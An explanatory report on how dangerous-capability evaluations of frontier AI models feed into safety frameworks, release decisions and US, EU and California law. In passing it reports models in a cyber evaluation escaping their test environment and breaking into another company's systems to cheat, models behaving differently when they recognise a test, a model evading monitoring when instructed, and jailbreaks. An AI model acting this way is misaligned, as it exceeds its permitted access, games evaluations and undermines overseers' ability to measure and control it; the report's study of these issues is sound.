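# How regulators turn a model's evaluation scores into legal and deployment decisions

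## What stands between a test score and a release decision?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test them before release for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of exam questions, a hacking exercise, or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks. They can rely on the tests only partly because someone must interpret a score before using it to make a decision.

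Many developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or loss of control of a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. At release, the developer reports the model's tests and safeguards in a system card.

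### One score, followed to a decision

The reasoning from a test score to a release decision has five steps. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals attack companies. Testers give the model forty exercises, each in a copy of a small firm's network. The model starts with one stolen password and has to reach a protected file.

1. **Score.** The model completes 26 of the 40 exercises, or 65%.
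2. **Capability claim.** The model can break into the network of an ordinary small firm without expert help.
3. **Threshold judgement.** The developer's framework demands stronger safeguards for any model that "can carry out a damaging intrusion against a defended organisation with little human guidance". The developer concludes that it cannot rule this out.
4. **Risk estimate, given the safeguards.** With filters and monitoring in place, release would lead to about 40 extra successful attacks a year.
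5. **Decision.** The developer releases the model to the public with those safeguards switched on.

Interpreting a test score means assuming that the model passed by using the skill under test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recounts the episode. A stolen answer counts as a pass unless somebody checks, although stealing it may take more skill than the exercise did. Scores can also be too low if testers have poor tools or too little time for elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

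The 26 passes support a claim about small firms only if the exercises resemble real networks in the ways that matter. Reynolds (2026) explains the difficulty in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, the 26 passes fit both "can break into small firms" and "can solve exercises of this design when no defender is watching". These descriptions match the same results on all forty exercises but may predict different results on a real network. Chance adds a margin of roughly fifteen percentage points either way. A longer test would shrink that margin, but even four hundred more exercises from the same template would not help determine which description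 is correct.

The framework defines the threshold in words, without a number, so someone must also assume that a particular score on the exercises corresponds to the ability it describes. Suppose the developer decided beforehand that a score below 50% would show that the model had not crossed the threshold. With a score of 65%, the model could have crossed it, but the score would not prove that it had, because the exercises had no defenders and the threshold concerns a "defended organisation".

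A developer in this position can test further. The Frontier Model Forum describes a progression from comparing the new model with an older one already judged safe, to testing for a specific skill that experts consider a bottleneck, to simulating large parts of an attack from end to end. The later methods take more resources but rely on fewer assumptions. A developer can instead apply the safeguards for a threshold without proof that the model has crossed it, as our invented developer does. This is called precautionary activation.

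Estimating risk requires facts about the world outside the model. Suppose 200 criminal groups already attack firms of this size, each succeeds five times a year, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Without the model, there are 1,000 successful attacks a year and $200 million in losses. If unrestricted use of the model would raise the number of successes by 40%, it would add 400 successful attacks and $80 million in losses. Safeguards that stop 90% of these added attacks would leave 40 attacks and $8 million in losses, while safeguards that stop 60% would leave 160 attacks and $32 million. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk and the risk after them residual risk.

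That sum doesn't use the 65% directly. Someone first has to convert it into "40% more successes", a measure of uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Uplift can differ sharply between part of a task and the whole. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. To make the conversion more explicit, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes feeding test results into Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk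 Management*, still describe risk modelling for frontier AI as at an early stage compared with the practice in other safety-critical industries.

The baseline is also a choice. The sum above compares a world with the model to a world without it. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, the developer may estimate its own model's added risk as close to zero. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline shifts this way, total risk can rise while each release looks harmless.

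The final step, deciding whether to release the model, requires a value judgement that no evaluation could supply. Whether $8 million a year in other people's losses is acceptable depends on the model's benefits, including its use by defenders, and on who gets to weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

Reynolds's central point is that a developer might have good evidence for every one of these steps and still have a bad argument, because one step may not lead to the next. In the invented case, one team might have run the forty exercises in April on a model without filters, while another tested the filters in June on a later version, against typed questions from individual users. Even if both studies were sound, they would not show that the filters stop a long automated intrusion of the kind that earned the 65%. Reynolds gives a real parallel from legal software, where vendors cited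 how they had built their research tools to advertise them as free of hallucinations (false or made-up output). A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a limit set in advance that, once crossed, requires closer scrutiny or further action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the main types, which differ in how much of the chain from test score to release decision they use.

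A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model or its developer. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A developer can tell whether it has crossed the threshold without running any evaluations. Compute is a proxy for danger only because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The threshold misses small models that better algorithms have made dangerous and includes large models with only benign abilities. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute at best an initial filter.

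A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Company frameworks use this type most. It is more closely tied to actual harm than compute is, and developers find it easier to measure than risk. But it doesn't account for circumstances, so the invented threshold above gives the same result whether 200 criminal groups are waiting for the model or 20,000. It also works badly for harms that do not show up as skill at a task, such as violations of fundamental rights.

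A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm may be. Other industries have long used such thresholds. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits directly address the harm people care about, but they depend on failure records and well-understood ways of failing, which frontier AI mostly lacks. A developer would therefore be comparing a precise limit with an estimate built on guesses like the 40% above. The comparison also tends to omit harms that are hard to quantify.

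### Who interprets, and who decides

The developer usually writes the framework, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides on release. European law leaves much of this in place. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The European Commission describes the accompanying Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. According to the summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the Code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed. They choose the criteria themselves, but Georgetown University's CSET points out that they must do so in advance, so that they cannot relax the standard when a launch date approaches.

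Private firms and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supply findings as outside testers. They usually work by agreement with the developer. EY reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced voluntary arrangements with several companies for access to models before release. A tester can contradict a developer's claim about capability, but that does not give it the power to stop the product.

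A statute defines a regulator's legal powers. California's attorney general, for example, can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53 but has to show that a breach occurred. A minister or president can draw on broader powers, especially those for national security, and has much more discretion over when and how to act.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), spreads these roles across the US government. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for advanced ones. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models reach that threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan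 to release it to other trusted partners. One institution can also hold two roles, as the Commerce Department does by administering export controls and housing CAISI, which tests models.

### What a result can do in law

A test result can trigger a duty, but it does not always do so. If the invented developer had signed the EU Code and its estimate of 40 extra attacks exceeded its own criterion, it would be committed to holding the model back until further safeguards reduced the risk. A high score on the classified US tests may make a model a covered frontier model, but the order keeps participation voluntary and disclaims mandatory licensing, so the label alone does not oblige the developer to hand anything over.

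A test result can also be evidence that a developer has broken a legal duty. Suppose the developer states in its system card that the model cannot carry out multi-stage intrusions, but its own files record the 26 passes. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The developer would presumably reply that exercises without defenders show little about real networks. The legal dispute would then be about whether the passes show that the model has the capability. Penalties run to $1 million per violation, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish a framework and failing to report a critical safety incident as other examples of violations. A developer that accurately described a dangerous model and still released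 it would not have broken the rule on misleading statements.

Finally, officials can issue a discretionary order if they decide that a result justifies action, even though no published threshold requires it. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer to comply. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a possible jailbreak, which it considered narrow and minor. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order's most likely legal basis was an export control statute that lets the Commerce Department impose licence requirements by private letter.

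Officials may be able to change a release without issuing an order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The request formally imposed no duty and alleged no breach. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and it offers no direct evidence of why OpenAI agreed.

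## How much can a test score show about a dangerous capability?

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided someone has checked that it didn't cheat. A model that breaks into a test network once has the ability to do so, even if its other attempts failed. Failure is harder to interpret. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool, refused the request or had bad luck. To show that the ability is absent, a tester has to rule out these other explanations. Even then, the model may succeed later if someone builds a better tool or finds a better way to instruct it.

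Developers often have to argue that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, which is harder than showing that it has. They need to make this argument if they want to release the model without stronger safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models.

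### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose the hypothetical developer from the previous section builds a harder exercise, in which a defender watches the network and shuts out intruders. The model fails all 50 attempts. How often might it succeed in the long run?

Call the true chance of success on each attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. When p is 1%, this comes to about 60%, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would more likely than not get through the whole test without a success. As p rises, 50 straight failures become less likely. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which they would happen only 5% of the time:

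(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

This gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.8% per attempt. The true rate could be zero, but at that confidence level the test can't rule out a rate as high as 5.8%.

An attacker can keep trying, and at a success rate of 5.8%, 50 new attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A model that failed every attempt in the test could therefore still give the next person who makes 50 attempts a very good chance of a break-in. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an average cost of around $10 for long hacking runs, which would put 50 attempts at about $500. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 1%, the developer would need 299 failures without a success, and to reach 0.1% it would need about 3,000.

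The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a faulty tool ruins all 50, they provide little more evidence than one attempt. The bound applies only to further attempts with the same model, tools, time limit and exercise.

### Weak elicitation

Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could have done with better tools, better instructions or more time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits how the model was elicited is really a claim about a test configuration.

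Time is the best-studied part of the gap. Testers usually limit it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five sets of tasks with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, well above the usual limits for most of the sets. The models could summarise earlier work when their working memory filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score, although the gain varied widely between models. Scores on a software engineering test and a medical test rose by only about 0.3 points.

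Hacking is one of the tasks where a model's score depends on its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results from 71 hacking tasks, and all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation: the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of expert work to fourteen.

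A low token budget can make the calculation about 50 failures misleading. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would see no successes, even in 3,000 attempts. In a less extreme illustration from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million. An increase of that size could move the same model across a capability threshold.

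Generous testing can also make a model look more useful than it would be in practice. McFadyen and colleagues gave full credit if any of a model's many answers was right, and in half of their main runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. The generous rule seems fair for hacking, because an intruder can usually see whether an attack has worked. It suits biology less well, because a novice with five conflicting protocols may not know which one is right and may need weeks in a laboratory to find out.

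A model that refuses to answer can score low even if it is capable of answering, and a jailbreak might defeat its safeguards. Some researchers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score may not predict what they will do in ordinary use.

### Tests that all strong models pass

Question sets used to give developers a fairly convincing way to rule out danger. If a model did worse than biologists on questions about laboratory work, it seemed unlikely to guide an amateur through that work, because the questions tested knowledge that such guidance would require.

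In 2025, developers of the strongest models could no longer point to low scores as evidence that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The high score did not prove that o3 could help a novice make a virus, since knowing the answers is only part of the work, but it meant OpenAI could not use the test to rule that out.

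Evaluators call a test saturated when strong models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In AISI's cyber testing, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached nearly 100% and were beginning to exceed what the tests could measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Saturation also makes it less useful for a developer to run a quick first check comparing a new model with an older one it already considers safe. If both score 98%, the new model could be slightly or far better.

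The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to choose tests that still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and says developers typically write harder versions when a test stops doing so. The harder versions make it possible to compare models again, at least for a while. They can restore the old argument for safety only if the strongest models fail the harder questions and those questions cover something an attacker would need.

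### Tasks that stand in for real attacks

Agent tasks are closer to real attacks than question sets are, because the model has to run commands and adjust to the results. A success, which testers can often check automatically, is good evidence that the model can do at least that task. But many tasks isolate one skill. AISI describes the tasks in its narrow cyber suite as self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which cover only some of the abilities relevant to a real attack.

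High scores on separate skills can overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole operation. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and any failure ends the attack, its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19%. A model that can recover from its mistakes would do better, which is one reason to test complete sequences. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* did this with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

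Testing the model alone can also understate the danger. A criminal group may already hold stolen passwords or have a member who can take over where the model gets stuck. For that group, a model that completes 28 of 32 steps could be nearly as useful as one that completes them all, even though neither the model nor the group would succeed alone.

Human uplift trials compare how people perform with and without the model. The results are much closer than a model's test score to the quantity needed to estimate risk, because they reflect people's mistakes and misunderstandings as well as the model's knowledge. But they take longer to obtain and depend heavily on who takes part.

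### The choice of comparison group

When a model outscores virologists on a question set, the result shows that the model has extensive knowledge, but not how much it would add to what an amateur could do with a search engine. To measure that, researchers need to compare a group of amateurs who have the model with a group who don't.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* made this comparison for biology tasks that people can do on a computer.

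The 2026 study gave written and multiple-choice tasks to ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and coding and agent tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet across eight sets of tasks. Readers can't judge the importance of that ratio without knowing the internet-only group's accuracy, because it could mean a rise from 1% to about 4% or from 20% to about 83%.

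The same review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial that finds little benefit to novices would not show how much the model could help a disaffected graduate student. METR argues that trials with teams of experts are essential for some threats but will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

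The human comparison also matters for agent tasks, because AISI's figure of fourteen hours depends on how long experts take to complete them. The institute timed people on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Those estimates could be too high or too low.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial of 153 people mentioned in the previous section. Participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

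For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The trial's funders, who included the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

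Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

This result does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

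Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. From the upper end, they conclude that an average effect much above 2.6-fold is unlikely. This upper limit is probably the most useful number for a risk estimate, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also describes an average novice, and a regulator may worry more about an unusually capable one.

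The group without models was essential. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how 77 forecasters and specialists expected the study to turn out. Their median prediction was 12% success without models and 27% with them. Virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 30% and 40%. If the researchers had tested only people with models and relied on virologists to estimate the success rate without them, they might have concluded that AI made novices much worse. If they had assumed that no novice could finish unaided, the four successes would have looked like dangerous uplift.

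Researchers also disagree about why so few people succeeded. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't convey, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after examining the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA fragments for the assembly task. Only 12 of them succeeded, about 21%, which made practical skill seem like the main obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a workable method, and the success rate among them was 41%.

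Bad advice from the models, and not just lack of practical skill, therefore seems to account for some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with poorly written questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

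Repeating such a trial for every release would be difficult. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of leading biology question sets, but it took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. A developer that can't wait may use precautionary activation instead.

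METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, developers could strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. This would not work for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are already public, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

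## How do AI companies decide that a threshold has been crossed?

A company has to decide how to treat its model even without conclusive evidence, and it does so using rules it wrote itself. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

The table paraphrases the main biological and cyber thresholds in three companies' frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying the framework when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, but its entries in the table are based on version 3.0, from September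 2025.

| Company | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. | None in this policy |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. | Critical: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |
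| Google DeepMind | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by what a model can do or help someone do. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but they are partly risk thresholds. Their definitions refer to "expected harm", which depends on facts about the world, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

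None of the biological thresholds specifies a number. One company could therefore call the 1.42-fold improvement estimated from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial "significant" help, and another could disagree, without either contradicting its own framework.

Two of the companies use a fixed baseline, which avoids the shifting comparison that Ziosi and colleagues warned about. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For its second, higher biological threshold, which covers novel weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

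Anthropic's higher threshold is also unusually specific. To cross it, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, and the resulting weapon must be capable of doing at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53.

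### What counts as evidence, and who decides

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its staff now make a written argument from all the evidence, so an outsider can no longer point to a score and show that the company should have acted on it. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its current policy, noting that developers may disagree widely about what makes a risk assessment good.

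Google DeepMind (2025) says it starts with early-warning evaluations, then conducts a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. It is less open about how it chooses the thresholds, which it attributes to "ongoing analysis" without giving details, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

Company executives or an internal body make the final decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint board members. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. At OpenAI,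 a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before a broad release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new section on governance thin.

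OpenAI has the clearest rule about what happens after a model crosses a threshold. If a model reaches High, the company may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the same condition also applies during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections for models that cross its lower biological threshold, and to extend them to more kinds of use for models that cross the higher one. It also lists stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

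### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In 2025 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models up to then had run under ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model under ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so Anthropic had to show that a dangerous capability was absent.

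Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk at an acceptable level, and that a ratio of 5 or more would raise it well above that level.

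The result was on the acceptable side of both numbers, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway. The decision is easier to understand given the trial's small size. Each group had about ten people, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the true averages were 20% and 65%, well within those margins, the ratio would be 3.25. The trial also graded written plans, not laboratory work. The ratio could therefore be misleading in either direction, and it was too close to 2.8 to support a claim that the model was "sufficiently far away".

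Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explained that the company could not clearly rule out the risk for Opus 4, as it had for every earlier model. The company called its activation of the protections "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one treated as though it had. The safeguards were the same, so there was little difference for users, but the precautionary wording let Anthropic release the model without first settling whether it had passed the threshold. Anthropic still had to check that the model did not need safeguards stronger than ASL-3.

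The safeguards included classifiers that blocked dangerous exchanges in real time and others that searched for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic had prepared them in advance. Its previous model had not required ASL-3, but the company expected that later ones might, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Much of the work needed to act on Opus 4's ambiguous result was therefore done before the result came in.

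### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and complete long tasks for a user. The company had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and had begun strengthening its safeguards and bringing in outside experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited this as a precedent.

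OpenAI's threshold for High capability was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said in ChatGPT agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could do so, but it treated the model as High capability and turned on the matching safeguards as a precaution.

The wording of the two policies seems to have given OpenAI more freedom than Anthropic. Anthropic needed to show that its model was far from the threshold and could not. OpenAI's duty to hold back a release applied to models that "reach" High, so OpenAI could have argued that an unproven capability did not count. It faced the same choice later in cybersecurity, where GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in that area in February 2026.

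### When precaution is worth the cost

A simple rule captures the logic of both decisions. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, B the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. A developer should apply them when

p × B > C

The break-even probability is C divided by B. In the first section's example, a hypothetical developer's unrestricted model would add $80 million a year in losses from cyberattacks. Safeguards that stop 90% of the added attacks would prevent $72 million of those losses. If the safeguards cost $20 million a year in computing, staff and lost business, the developer should apply them once p exceeds 20/72, or about 28%.

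Suppose that a model past a biological threshold would create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Safeguards that prevent 80% of that loss would be worth $800 million. If they also cost $20 million, the break-even probability falls to 2.5%. A developer who sees a 10% chance that its model has crossed each threshold should apply the biological safeguards, which have an expected benefit of $80 million, but not the cyber safeguards, which have an expected benefit of only $7.2 million.

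When the possible harm is this large, even a small chance that the model has crossed the threshold justifies safeguards, so a company can act because it cannot rule out a crossing. That would be a poor reason if the harm were small or the safeguards very burdensome. The burden can be substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Filters can also block legitimate users' work.

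The rule works less well if the company counts only its own losses. In the biological example, suppose the developer would bear only 1% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold, the safeguards would save the company only $8 million, less than their $20 million cost, so a company thinking only of its profits would leave them off. This is a reason to give someone other than the developer a say in the decision, even if the developer's tests are excellent.

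Activating safeguards as a precaution also weakens a company's incentive to keep testing, because proof that the model has crossed the threshold would change little, at least until the model approaches the next one.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's decision on Astra went through both stages in less than a month. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

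By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it published in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

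OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, which requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. The published examples cover one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. Someone could reasonably have asked for more examples, but OpenAI generalised from a few difficult successes, which increased its own obligations.

The company then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, and the framework gives no number for that either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already described the required level of assurance against misuse as very unclear. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and no other safeguard existed, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past a refusal at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers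 and monitors accounts, and it at first limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI both published this evidence against the release and decided, by its own standard, that the evidence did not prevent it.

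### Can companies be trusted to grade themselves?

The Michael Dukakis Institute, which campaigns for a public registry of model capabilities, praised OpenAI's openness about Astra but objected that OpenAI had created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold and done the assessment itself. The institute argued that nobody outside the company could say how the label compared with another developer's.

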